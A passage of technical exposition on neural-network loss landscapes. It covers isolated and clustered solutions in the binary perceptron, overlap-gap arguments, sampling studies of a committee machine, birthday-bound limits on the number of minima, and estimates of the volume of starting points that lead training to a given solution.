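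A single peak does not rule out clusters, because there may be so many that two random solutions almost never share one. With a million equally likely clusters, only one pair of solutions in a million would share a cluster. Zecchina and Perrupato describe such a phase in random 3-SAT, a puzzle with true-or-false variables in which each constraint involves three of them. Between about 3.92 and 4.27 constraints per variable, the theory predicts that the number of clusters grows exponentially with the number of variables. To detect such clusters, one has to start from a solution and count the others at each distance from it.

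### Isolated solutions in the binary perceptron

The binary perceptron is a one-layer network whose weights are all +1 or −1. Its output is the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. Each random example rules out half of all weight vectors, so with N weights and P examples, the average number of solutions is 2^(N−P). This average falls below one when P exceeds N, which limits the network's capacity to at most one example per weight. The actual capacity is lower, about 0.833 examples per weight, because a few exceptional data sets with huge numbers of solutions raise the average. Krauth and Mézard predicted this figure in 1989, and mathematicians have since proved it.

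Almost all solutions of a binary perceptron are isolated at every ratio of examples to weights below the capacity. Gong and Li (2026) proved in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that all but a vanishing fraction of solutions differ from every other solution in the signs of more than δN of the N weights, where the constant δ depends on the ratio but not on N.

A rough calculation shows why. With 10,000 weights and 5,000 examples, the sum for each example is typically about 100 in size, and flipping one weight changes it by about 2. The flip therefore has about a 0.6% chance of reversing the output for a given example. Across all 5,000 examples, it reverses about 32 outputs on average. The chance that it reverses none is about 10⁻¹⁴, so none of the 10,000 possible single flips is likely to give another solution.

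Flipping k weights reverses about √k times as many outputs as flipping one, but the number of ways to choose the k weights grows much faster. By this estimate, other solutions begin to appear when about 20 of 10,000 weights (0.2%) differ. "Isolated" solutions can therefore have neighbours much closer than the 5,000 flips that separate two unrelated weight vectors.

The estimate fixes a weight vector first and then draws examples that the vector classifies correctly. This makes data sets with many solutions more likely than they would be if the examples were drawn first and one of their solutions were picked at random. Gong and Li's proof avoids this difference by letting the number of examples vary randomly, which makes the relevant events easier to separate.

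The result also depends on the weights being binary. If the weights can vary continuously and no output lies exactly on the boundary between two labels, a small enough change to the weights leaves every label the same, so the solution can't be an isolated point.

### Rare clusters that algorithms find

Isolated solutions should be hard to find, because nothing nearby indicates that a search is getting close. Yet efficient algorithms solve the binary perceptron when there are few enough examples. According to *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026), the best proven guarantee so far is for an algorithm by Jo and Lee that sets the weights one at a time and works up to 0.327 examples per weight.

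Physicists proposed in 2015 that such algorithms find unusual solutions. They weighted each solution by the number of others near it, so that solutions in crowded regions dominated the calculation. The local entropy is the logarithm of the number of solutions at a given distance from a solution, divided by N. It is positive close to the unusual solutions but not close to typical ones. The crowded regions contain an exponentially small share of all solutions, so a calculation that weights every solution equally misses them.

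Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that, with few enough examples per weight, there is a rare connected cluster of solutions whose furthest members differ in almost every weight. They also proved that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in such a cluster, as experiments had already suggested. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) notes that algorithms usually find solutions in dense clusters, and that these solutions generalise differently from typical ones.

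The other part of the explanation is that algorithms can't find isolated solutions. Li and Schoenbach proved this for online algorithms, which receive the inputs belonging to one weight at a time and must fix that weight before seeing the next. Suppose such an algorithm is heading for a solution that has no other solution within 100 weight flips. Once all but the last 100 weights are fixed, only one setting of those 100 can give a solution, because any two settings differ by at most 100 flips. The algorithm would have to choose each remaining weight correctly without seeing the inputs for later ones. Li and Schoenbach showed that the probability of success goes to zero as the network grows, however much computing time the algorithm has.

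Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* that a stable algorithm, one whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly, finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.84. If a stable algorithm almost always finds some solution, the probability that this solution is isolated goes to zero.

These theorems may not apply to training deep networks. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training could lead two image classifiers to solutions separated by a large barrier. They changed the weights, not the data, but training this sensitive to the starting weights may also be too sensitive to the data for the theorems to apply.

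### The overlap gap

A set of solutions has an overlap gap if any two solutions are either very similar or very different, never in between. Proofs that use the gap to rule out stable algorithms compare solutions for different but related data sets.

Suppose that, however many examples in a data set are replaced, no solution for the new data set has an overlap between 0.3 and 0.7 with a solution for the original. A stable algorithm's output changes only slightly when a few examples are replaced. If the examples are replaced a few at a time and the algorithm is rerun after each change, the overlap between its new output and its first output falls gradually from 1. Once all the examples are new, the overlap is near 0 because the two data sets are unrelated. At some step the overlap must have been between 0.3 and 0.7, so the algorithm must have failed to find a solution for at least one of the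 data sets.

The argument covers only stable algorithms. Gong and Li mention XORSAT, a puzzle whose constraints are linear equations in true-or-false variables. Its solutions can be frozen into separate clusters, which makes several kinds of local algorithm fail, but Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, still solves it quickly. Li and Schoenbach also note that an overlap gap does not always make a problem hard.

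For the binary perceptron, local entropy theory suggests that the densest clusters of solutions stay connected up to about 0.77 training examples per weight and then break apart. Zecchina and Perrupato describe the conjecture that this break creates an overlap gap and makes learning hard even for sophisticated algorithms. Solutions would still exist up to 0.833, but no efficient algorithm would find them.

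| Claim about the binary perceptron | Status |
|---|---|
| Solutions exist up to about 0.833 examples per weight | Proved |
| Almost all solutions are isolated, whatever the ratio | Proved |
| With few examples per weight, there is a rare connected cluster that an efficient algorithm can find | Proved |
| Online algorithms almost never find isolated solutions | Proved |
| No efficient algorithm of any kind finds isolated solutions | Conjectured |
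| The densest clusters break apart at about 0.77, and learning becomes hard | Conjectured |

The number of solutions also depends on where the labels come from. If another binary perceptron generates them, that network's weights are always a solution. Zecchina and Perrupato report exponentially many solutions below about 1.25 examples per weight and only one above it. Above that threshold, every training run that reaches zero error would therefore end at the same weights.

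### A committee machine with 1,000 weights

In *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) measured the overlaps between solutions found by gradient descent in a network with continuous weights. Their tree committee machine has 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden ReLU units, each with its own 20 inputs. The 1,000 input weights are trained, and the output weights are fixed at +1 or −1. Because each unit receives different inputs, exchanging two units changes the function. The network therefore has no permutation symmetry, and weight vectors can be compared without alignment.

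The main experiments used 1,800 random examples, or 1.8 per weight. This is about the most that gradient descent could fit, although solutions exist for up to about 2.65 examples per weight. After roughly ten million passes through the data, the solutions had zero training error, and the distribution of overlaps between them had a single peak near 0.6. At that overlap, two solutions are about 0.89 times their own length apart, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors.

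In 1,000 dimensions, overlaps between random Gaussian vectors have a standard deviation of only 0.03, so an overlap of 0.6 is far above chance, but it doesn't mean that the solutions form separate clusters. The same distribution of overlaps would result if every solution were the sum of one shared vector and an independent random part, with the shared vector making up 60% of the squared length. Subtracting the average solution would then leave vectors that are almost perpendicular. A shared part is expected here because all the runs fit the same labels with the same units in the same places.

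To find out whether the solutions were connected, Zambon and colleagues explored the landscape with hybrid Monte Carlo, a random sampling method that uses the gradient to take long steps. At a low temperature, the sampler could not move far from its starting solution. Weight vectors from the same trajectory had overlaps close to 1, and those from different trajectories had overlaps near 0.63. A histogram of all these overlaps would have two peaks, but the peak near 1 would appear because the sampler stayed near its starting point, not because separate trainings ended close together.

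At a much higher temperature, where the network made errors on up to about 30% of examples, the sampler moved freely, and overlaps within and between trajectories formed the same single peak near 0.6. Zambon and colleagues describe this as compatible with replica symmetry.

They also used a method that they call a double ratchet to search for paths between low-temperature solutions:

1. Start one sampler at each of two solutions.
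2. Let both move at random at low temperature, and keep track of the shortest distance reached between them so far.
3. Whenever they move further apart than that, add a penalty that grows with the excess. Moves that bring them closer together carry no penalty.
4. Stop when they meet.

The samplers met without crossing a significant barrier, and the training error stayed at zero. Direct paths between the same solutions, with the length of the weight vector held fixed, had much higher barriers, so the solutions were connected only by winding paths. The meeting points of different pairs were more similar to one another than the original solutions were, which suggests that the paths lead through a common central region.

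Zambon and colleagues explored that region by tying five solutions to their average and gradually strengthening the tie until all five came together. Centres found this way had lower loss than the original solutions, and their average overlap with one another was 0.90, which corresponds to a distance of 0.45 times their length. There were still small barriers on the direct paths between them. They compare the whole low-loss region to a spiky body with a narrow, uneven centre, where the gradient-descent solutions lie on the spikes.

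At the higher temperature, the sampler's weight vectors had an overlap of only about 0.58 with the centres and never came close to them. The lower loss near the centres did not make up for the far greater number of weight vectors elsewhere.

With only 200 examples, or 0.2 per weight, the sampler moved freely at every temperature tested. As the temperature approached zero, the barriers on direct paths between the sampled weight vectors disappeared. However, in replica calculations at 0.1 examples per weight, the error on the direct path between two solutions drawn uniformly from all solutions rises as soon as the path leaves either end. Solutions that classify every example by a wide enough margin do have an error-free direct path to all the others. They form the centre of a star, the shape that Lin and colleagues looked for in deep networks, and training on cross-entropy loss favours them.

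With fewer examples per weight, the solution region in this model changes from spikes joined by winding paths to a flat region that is easy to sample. Gradient-descent solutions and freely moving samples did not fall into a few groups in either case.

### Five peaks in trained ReLU networks

One experiment with trained networks reports a hierarchy of clusters. In *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits, with 100 or 200 runs for each width. With Adam, the distribution of distances between solutions had a single peak for up to 256 hidden units, several peaks for 512 and five for 1,024. With stochastic gradient descent, it had a single peak at every width.

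Liao and colleagues did not compare these distances with a random baseline. They fitted a Gaussian curve to each histogram of distances, which tests only whether the histogram is bell-shaped. The curve's position and width came from the data, so it can't show how large the distances between random weight vectors would be or how much they would vary.

The lack of a baseline affects how Liao and colleagues interpret their results for stochastic gradient descent. In wider networks, the average distance between solutions grew and the spread of distances shrank, which they take to mean that the solutions were concentrated in a small area. Random vectors show the same trend. With the starting weights they used, the average distance between untrained networks would rise from about 16 with 64 hidden units to 43 with 1,024, while the standard deviation would fall from about 0.06 to 0.03, so the wider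 networks would be further apart and more nearly equidistant.

The treatment of permutation symmetry is also doubtful. Liao and colleagues say they reordered the solutions with their clustering algorithm to reduce its effect. But their published algorithm groups whole networks and does not reorder the hidden units inside them. If they did nothing else, they measured distances between unaligned weight vectors.

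Differences in vector length could explain the five peaks without any clusters, just as solutions on two shells can give three peaks. For example, if all the weight vectors are perpendicular and have squared lengths of 1.0, 1.2 or 1.4, the squared distance between two runs can take five values: 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 or 2.8. The shortest vectors would be closest to one another and form a single dark block in a matrix of distances. Liao and colleagues describe one such block for the 1,024-unit network, but they do not report a plot of the vectors' lengths, which would test this explanation.

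The tree of clusters adds little evidence, because hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any set of points, including random ones. When Liao and colleagues plotted the distances between the clusters the algorithm had formed, clear blocks appeared even for the 256-unit network, whose original distances had one peak and no obvious groups. The five peaks do depart from a single bell curve, but they do not establish replica symmetry breaking.

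### Why a dense cluster can look equidistant

Theory predicts dense clusters of solutions that algorithms can find, but independently trained networks usually look scattered. Both can be true because what physicists call a dense cluster can be large.

If a network has 1,000 binary weights and every weight vector within 100 flips of some centre is a solution, this cluster contains more than 10¹³⁹ solutions, each with at least 100 neighbours one flip away. Almost 90% of them are exactly 100 flips from the centre, but the flipped weights are mostly different for each solution. Two random solutions from the cluster therefore differ in about 180 weights, with a standard deviation of about 6. Even among a million random pairs, the closest would probably differ in about 150 weights.

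The histogram of distances would have one narrow peak, as it would for scattered solutions, even though all the solutions belong to one dense cluster. The only difference is that the peak would be closer to zero, since two unrelated weight vectors would differ in about 500 places. A second peak would appear only if runs reached different clusters and there were few enough clusters for some runs to share one. The clusters in Abbe, Li and Sly's theorem stretch almost all the way across weight space, so distances between their members could be close to those between random vectors.

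In ordinary networks, permutation symmetry can hide even the shift of the peak. If two runs overlap by 0.6 when their hidden units are in matching order, shuffling the units of one run brings the overlap close to zero. Fort and colleagues found nearly perpendicular solutions but did not align their hidden units, so these solutions could have as much in common as Zambon and colleagues' solutions do.

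### From random data to real data

Most of these results concern random inputs with random labels, which contain no rule to learn. Real images have strong correlations between pixels, and their labels follow a pattern.

Zambon and colleagues repeated part of their study with photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. The network had 32 hidden units, each receiving one row of the image. Gradient descent reached its limit at about 0.8 examples per weight, or 820 images, compared with 1.8 for random data. The low-loss region still had spikes and a connected centre, but the centre was larger and the paths were rougher. The average overlap between centres fell from 0.90 to 0.84. These results are encouraging for the theory, but they cover only one pair of classes and a network with about a thousand weights.

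Zecchina and Perrupato describe a model that is closer to real data in another way. A simple rule generates the labels from a few hidden variables, and the network receives many redundant features computed from those variables. Only its binary output weights are trainable. With too few weights, the network can't fit the data. With somewhat more, solutions exist, but the dense clusters are disconnected and none of the algorithms tested could fit the data. With more still, the dense clusters merge and learning becomes easy. Isolated solutions still outnumber the others, but they generalise poorly, and algorithms that target them take exponentially long.

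The number of examples per weight gives a rough idea of which results might apply to a real network. Lipton's digit classifier had 60,000 training images and 819,557 weights, or about 0.07 examples per weight, which is well inside the range where the committee machine's solutions are easy to sample. Gamst and Walker's toy network had 320 data points and 136 weights, or about 2.4 examples per weight, and could not fit the data fully. It may be more like the committee machine near its capacity, so its scattered solutions are a poor guide to whether large networks' solutions are connected. Both comparisons are loose, because a network's capacity depends on its architecture and on the data.

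Large language models fit this scheme less easily. The small GPT-2 models that Zhang and colleagues trained had about 33 tokens of text per weight, and no setting of the weights would predict every token correctly. Their closest counterpart in the theory is a system at a temperature above zero, which makes some errors. The committee machine had a single peak of overlaps in that regime, but nobody has shown that language models behave the same way.

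## How many minima does the absence of repeats imply?

If training could reach only ten minima, eleven runs would have to include a repeat. A repeat becomes likely much sooner, because any pair of runs could match and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of runs. For the same reason, two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday.

### The birthday bound

Suppose training can reach K minima, all equally likely. The second run avoids the first run's minimum with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both earlier ones with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. The product of these factors is the probability that n runs show no repeat, which is about

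exp(−n(n − 1) / 2K)

This probability falls below 5% when K is smaller than about n(n − 1)/6. Twenty runs without a repeat therefore imply at least 63 minima with 95% confidence, and fifty runs imply at least 409. The exact product is slightly smaller than the approximation, so the exact limits are higher, about 70 for twenty runs.

Finding every minimum takes far more runs than finding the first repeat. With 10,000 equally likely minima, the chance of a repeat reaches one half after about 118 runs, but reaching all the minima takes about 98,000 runs on average.

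If researchers compare only a random sample of m pairs, each pair matches with probability 1/K, and finding no matches gives a lower limit of about m/3 for K. Gamst and Walker found no matches among a million pairs, which implies at least 330,000 minima. Checking all 12.8 billion pairs of the 160,000 networks from one training method could have supported a limit of over four billion. If there were ten million equally likely minima, for example, a sample of a million pairs would contain no matches about 90% of the time, although the full set would contain about 1,280.

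Copies of one minimum have the same loss, so if training has converged tightly, one could check all the networks for repeats by sorting them by loss and comparing the weight vectors of only those with nearly equal losses.

### When some minima are more likely than others

If training reaches minimum i with probability p_i, two runs end at the same minimum with probability Σp_i². The effective number of minima is 1/Σp_i². It equals K when all K minima are equally likely and is smaller otherwise.

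The effective number can be far below the true number. Suppose 99% of runs end in 1,000 equally likely common minima and the remaining 1% end in a trillion rare ones. The effective number is then about 1,020, and fifty runs would include no repeat about 30% of the time. A million runs would reach about 10,000 of the rare minima, nearly all only once. One could infer from those single visits that about 1% of runs end in a new minimum, but not whether there are a billion rare minima or a trillion.

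Unequal probabilities also weaken the birthday bound. If one minimum attracts 5% of runs and all the other runs end in different places, the effective number of minima is 400. The formula would give fifty runs less than a 5% chance of avoiding a repeat, but the true chance is 28%, because a repeat occurs only if at least two runs reach the common minimum. A single dominant minimum is the worst case, so the limits it gives hold for any set of probabilities.

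| Runs without a repeat | Minimum K if all are equally likely | Minimum effective number in any case | Largest possible share of one minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63 | 21 | 22% |
| 50 | 409 | 120 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1,650 | 460 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 167,000 | 45,000 | 0.47% |

Sampling pairs at random from a large set of runs largely avoids this problem, because the two runs in each pair reach the same minimum with probability Σp_i², whatever the individual probabilities are. Gamst and Walker's limit of 330,000 therefore applies to the effective number of minima.

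### Copies of one solution

Any count based on raw weights is inflated because it treats copies of a solution that differ only in the order of their hidden units as separate minima. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) proved that training reaches every reordered copy with equal probability if the starting weights within each layer are independent and have the same distribution. If the units start in a different order, every gradient step is reordered in the same way, so training ends at the correspondingly reordered solution. Because all starting orders are equally likely, all final orders are too.

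If each solution has M such copies, the effective number for raw weights is M times the effective number of distinct solutions. In networks with tanh units, reversing the signs of all a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) calculates that these two symmetries together give about 2.58 × 10⁵⁴ copies of each solution in a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. Even if that network had only one distinct solution, a repeat in the raw weights would take roughly 10²⁷ runs.

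### When exact repeats are impossible

If minima form continuous surfaces, the probability that two runs stop at exactly the same point is zero. Rescaling the units of a ReLU network produces one such surface. Weight decay should remove it, because Laurent and colleagues proved that exactly one rescaled version of a network has the smallest sum of squared weights, apart from degenerate cases. But when they used weight decay to train small networks of 392 weights, none reached that version. Researchers therefore have to rescale trained networks before looking for repeats, as Gamst and Walker did. Rescaling does not remove other flat directions, such as those in a network with more weights than its data can determine.

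Hardware noise can make runs that should be identical end at different weights, so the definition of a repeat needs some tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, check whether someone has reported a stretch of training honestly by repeating it and dividing the distance between the two endpoints by the average distance travelled. A similar ratio could define a repeat, but the standard would be hard for large models to meet, since even a rerun with the same seed can end far from the original.

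If we count two solutions closer than a distance r as the same, the effective number of minima is one divided by the fraction of pairs closer than r. If the minima are isolated points, this fraction levels off at Σp_i² as r shrinks. If runs end on a smooth surface, the fraction keeps falling. We can't tell these cases apart from a set of runs with no close pairs, because the observed fraction is zero at every small r.

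Gamst and Walker would also have found no duplicates if all their runs had stopped at random points on a single spherical valley in 136 dimensions.

Clustering algorithms don't solve the problem. Laurent and colleagues tried to use mean shift to count groups of trained networks. Mean shift moves each point towards the densest area nearby and counts the places where the points gather. The count depended heavily on the bandwidth, the distance that counts as "nearby", even for a simple network. This is expected when points are nearly equidistant, because a bandwidth well below the typical distance between them makes every network its own cluster, and one well above it merges them all.

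Instead of counting repeats, one can measure the volume of the region of starting points from which training reaches each minimum. If p_i is the share of starting points that lead to minimum i, averaging p_i over many runs gives Σp_i². Averaging 1/p_i gives the true number of minima, since each contributes p_i × 1/p_i = 1. In the example with a trillion rare minima, the 1% of runs that reach them would account for almost all of this average. The volumes are hard to measure, because in 136 dimensions a 1% error in a region's radius changes its volume by a factor of almost four. If the minima form a surface, one can measure the volume of the low-loss region instead, but this gives a size rather than a number of minima.

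### What fifty scattered runs rule out

The same calculation works for clusters. Suppose fifty runs with aligned hidden units contain no two in the same cluster. Then, with 95% confidence, no cluster attracts more than about 9% of runs, and the effective number of clusters is at least 120. This rules out five or fifty equally likely clusters, but not a thousand, since fifty runs would then all end in different clusters about 29% of the time.

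The limits in the table apply only after checking every run's nearest neighbour, because a few close pairs can go unnoticed in a histogram. They are also specific to the training method and the definition of closeness. They don't show that barriers separate the solutions, that the solutions compute different functions, or that the number of solutions grows exponentially with network size.

### Counting minima directly

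In very small networks, researchers can search for all the minima. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, adapted methods that chemists use to find the stable shapes of molecules:

1. Start at a minimum, change the weights at random and run a downhill search. Accept or reject the new minimum according to its loss, and repeat.
2. Search between pairs of minima for transition states, which are points where the gradient is zero and the loss curves downwards in exactly one direction.
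3. Follow the steepest path down both sides of each transition state to find which two minima it connects.

*Machine learning landscapes and predictions for patient outcomes* describes how such studies recognise repeats. The search continues until the gradient is almost zero, and then the loss alone is precise enough to tell minima apart. This merges symmetric copies, but it would also merge two different minima with the same loss.

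Mehta and colleagues studied networks with one to six hidden units and a penalty on large weights. The number of minima grew rapidly with the number of units and fell as the penalty became stronger. With six hidden units and a fairly strong penalty, only two minima remained, apart from the useless one where every weight is zero. One used all six units, and the other only three.

*Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks* (Verpoort, Lee and Wales, 2020) examined minima and transition states in deeper networks. With shallow networks or plentiful data, the landscape was funnel-shaped, which leads training towards the lowest loss. Deep networks with little data had more minima, but these had similar losses and only low barriers between them. Many of those minima would therefore be connected in a single region if slightly higher losses were allowed.

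The same methods have given counts of minima for networks that predict which shape a cluster of three atoms will settle into. The last column of the table gives the number of runs needed for an even chance of a repeat if all the minima were equally likely and symmetric copies counted as one.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Training examples | Minima found | Runs for an even chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
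| One, with 10 units | 74 | 1,000 | 122 | 13 |
| Two, with 5 units each | 69 | 1,000 | 3,630 | 71 |
| Three, with 4 units each | 72 | 1,000 | 13,298 | 136 |
| Two, with 5 units each | 69 | 100 | 65,591 | 302 |
| Three, with 4 units each | 72 | 100 | 193,036 | 517 |

The searches with 100 examples were far from complete, so the last two counts are lower limits. Even though the three-layer network has only 72 weights, fifty runs of it with 100 examples would have at least a 99% chance of showing no repeat. The number of minima depends as much on the data as on the architecture. The one-layer network had 490 minima when every training label was wrong, but only six when the examples came from a narrower range of starting positions.

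It is unclear how these counts extend to larger networks. *Loss Surface Modality of Feed-Forward Neural Network Architectures* (2019) reports that wider hidden layers effectively reduce the number of local minima, whereas Mehta and colleagues found that extra units increased it. *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks* (Becker, Zhang and Lee, 2018) analyses a simplified model from physics in which greater depth, with the number of parameters fixed, leads to fewer points of zero gradient. The table shows the opposite trend for minima. Its counts come from real networks, so they are better evidence about small networks, but extrapolating from 72 weights to millions would be a guess.

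### Exponentially many minima in one neuron

A network can have a vast number of minima even without hidden units to reorder. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* that a single neuron with d inputs and n training examples can have (n/d)^d local minima, with n/d rounded down to a whole number. The neuron adds up its weighted inputs and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error.

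The proof relies on the squashing function, which is nearly flat for large positive or negative totals. Suppose the neuron has one weight w and two training examples. The first has input 10 and target 0.55, and the second has input 0.7 and target 0.25. Near w = 0.02, the neuron fits the first example and the total squared error is about 0.06. Near w = −1.6, it fits the second example and the error is about 0.30. Between these weights, the error rises to about 0.32. The second minimum exists because the neuron's output for the first example is almost constant near w = −1.6, so a small change in w barely affects that example's error.

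Auer and colleagues showed that examples with suitable inputs can be added one after another, each creating a new minimum without removing the earlier ones. For d inputs, they gave each example only one nonzero input, so each weight has its own set of examples. Any combination of the minima for the individual weights is then a minimum for the whole neuron. Ten examples split evenly between two inputs give 5² = 25 minima, and 200 examples split evenly among 100 inputs give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

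The effective number could be much smaller. If training reached one of the two minima for each weight 90% of the time, it would be (1/0.82)¹⁰⁰, or about 400 million. That still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but it is a tiny fraction of the total.

The theorem shows that exponentially many minima are possible, but not that they are typical. Its examples are artificial, and no setting of the weights fits them all. Auer and colleagues proved that if some setting does fit every example, all the minima form a single connected surface. With cross-entropy loss instead of squared error, the landscape is convex even for examples that the neuron can't fit. Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data ever produce exponentially many minima. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) mentions a later result that, for artificial problems of this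 kind with many inputs, random starting weights are overwhelmingly likely to lie in the basin of a poor minimum.

### How many different functions?

There may be far fewer distinct functions than minima. Wiese and colleagues studied Bayesian neural networks, which assign a probability to every weight vector instead of choosing one. They sampled weights with Markov chains, random walks that spend more time at more probable weights, and asked how many independent chains it takes to visit every functionally distinct group of solutions.

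As an example, they assumed three groups, which a chain reaches with probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Their formula gives 1,274 chains for a 99% chance of visiting all three. The formula is very conservative because it multiplies the average number of chains needed, about 13, by roughly 100. A direct calculation gives only 56, since the chance that 56 chains all miss the rarest group is 0.92⁵⁶, or just under 1%. Because the three groups and their probabilities were assumed, neither figure estimates how many functions a network can learn.

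Their experiments provide some direct evidence. In a network with three hidden units, removing the symmetries left one group of solutions for one data set and three for another. In the network with 2.58 × 10⁵⁴ copies of each solution, the combined predictions had largely stopped changing after 1,274 chains. The functions that most affect the average prediction are therefore few enough to sample, but a function that only one chain in 10,000 reaches would barely change that average.

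## Can gradient training reach all the minima that exist?

A minimum can exist even if no training run ever ends there. Gamst and Walker built a perfect solution to their toy problem by hand, which guaranteed that such a minimum existed. In each of its five hidden layers, two units produce a rapid sawtooth wave and the other three carry a smooth curve, and the output adds the wave to the curve. The 320,000 trained networks had the same shape and could use any weights, but none reached a perfect fit. Nearly all of them reproduced the smooth curve without the sawtooth.

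The trained networks all lay at a distance of about 10 from the perfect solution and to one side of it. Random Gaussian points show the same pattern, so it can't explain why training missed the perfect solution.

### The approach to the perfect solution

The shape of the loss landscape is a better explanation. Gamst and Walker used the elastic-band method to trace a hundred low-loss paths from trained networks to the perfect solution. Most of each path was flat and slightly bumpy, and the loss fell sharply only near the perfect solution. A gradient measured on the flat stretch therefore gives almost no indication of the drop ahead. The network's output also hardly changed along this stretch, and the sawtooth appeared only at the end. The final descent was so narrow and winding that even points interpolated between neighbouring points on a path had a much higher loss.

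To measure how close to the perfect weights a run must start to recover them, Gamst and Walker ran 4,096 trials in which they added random noise of length up to 2 to those weights and retrained the network for 20,000 steps. Gradient descent could recover the perfect solution if the noise was small enough, but Adadelta never did. They suspect that Adadelta kept moving around the minimum without settling on it, so its failures don't necessarily mean that it moved away from it.

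Gamst and Walker had much less trouble with the same task when they used a larger network. The first one they trained with Adadelta came close to a perfect fit. Extra units add directions in which the weights can move, so a point that is a minimum in the small network may not be one in the larger network. The difficulty also depends on where the target comes from. Gamst and Walker expect a network to match the output of another trained network fairly easily, because training tends to produce smooth functions, whereas they designed their target to be jagged.

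### How rare is a suitable starting point?

How likely training is to reach a minimum depends on the volume of starting points that lead to it, weighted by the probability of each start. In high dimensions, small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. If one region is 0.9 times as wide as another in every direction, its volume is 0.9^n times the other's, where n is the number of dimensions.

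| Dimensions | Volume left after scaling the width by 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 136 | 1 part in 1.7 million |
| 1,000 | 1 part in about 10⁴⁶ |
| 819,557 | 1 part in about 10³⁷⁵⁰⁰ |

Two minima could therefore be almost equally wide in any one direction, yet training might almost always reach one and almost never the other. The ratio is far less extreme if the regions differ in only a few directions, because only those directions contribute to it.

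Most of Gamst and Walker's trained networks lay at a distance of 9.5 to 10.5 from the perfect solution. In 136 dimensions, the shell between those distances has about 10¹³⁹ times the volume of a ball of radius 1 around the solution, and about 10⁹⁸ times that of a ball of radius 2. Counting all 2.5 × 10¹⁰ reordered copies of the solution makes little difference to these ratios. However, the ratios are only a rough guide to how rarely a start leads to a perfect fit, because the set of starts that do could have long, thin arms reaching far from the minimum. The training runs give a more direct but much weaker limit. None of the 320,000 runs reached a perfect fit, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one start in 100,000 does, averaged over the two training methods.

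### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

The volume of starting points that lead to a minimum can be vastly larger than the volume of low-loss points around it. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, its loss is the squared length of the weight vector, and training runs start at random points in a ball of radius 1 around the origin. Every run reaches the single minimum at the centre. But the loss is below 0.01 only within 0.1 of the centre, and that smaller ball contains one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the starting volume, so random guessing would practically never land in it.

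Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the second kind of volume for real networks. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated that a random draw from its starting distribution has about a one in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of behaving almost identically to the trained network. That is nearly 12 factors of ten for each weight.

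The method moves away from the trained network in a random direction until its predictions have changed by a set amount, and records the distance. With n weights, the volume of the region within that limit is proportional to the average of the nth power of the distance. This average is very hard to estimate because, with 31 million weights, a direction in which the network can move just 1% further contributes about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much. A few thousand random directions will almost certainly miss the ones with the largest effect, so the estimate is typically too low by millions of orders of magnitude.

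Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. Because the method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, their figure is best read as a rough lower limit on the probability. It also covers only the neighbourhood of one trained network. Reordered copies of that network would add to the total, but even if all 31 million weights could be rearranged freely, there would be only about 10 to the power of 219 million orderings. Equally good networks that behave differently would add an unknown amount.

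The relative sizes of these neighbourhoods may still help to explain which solutions training finds. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with an extra penalty that made it perform badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, so minima that generalise badly exist and training can reach them if the loss is changed. By the end of training, however, the second network's neighbourhood had a smaller estimated volume than the first's.

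### Training without gradients

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) sampled typical solutions directly by drawing random weights until a network classified every example in a small training set correctly. They also used a search method that needs no gradients. Both methods gave test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. This supports the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight vectors that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the space, so an optimiser needs no special preference for them.

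The comparison depends on the scale of the starting weights. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein repeated it with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks per method. With the original, larger starting weights, guessed networks classified 82.8% of test images correctly on average, and trained ones 83.6%. With standard, smaller starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as every training image is classified correctly, and training stops close to where it began. Scale doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number doesn't change which label these networks choose.

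Peleg and Hein also started gradient training from the guessed networks, which improved nearly all of them. The guessed networks classified every training image correctly, but their loss was still well above its lowest value, so they were not minima. Random guessing samples from the weight vectors that fit the labels, a much larger set than the minima of the loss.

Making the networks wider barely changed how often random networks fitted the data or how accurate the ones that did were, but it improved the trained networks. The optimiser must therefore favour some solutions over others. Even in the narrowest network, training on 400 images produced weights that generalised well, so such weights exist at that width, but training on a few dozen images did not reach them.

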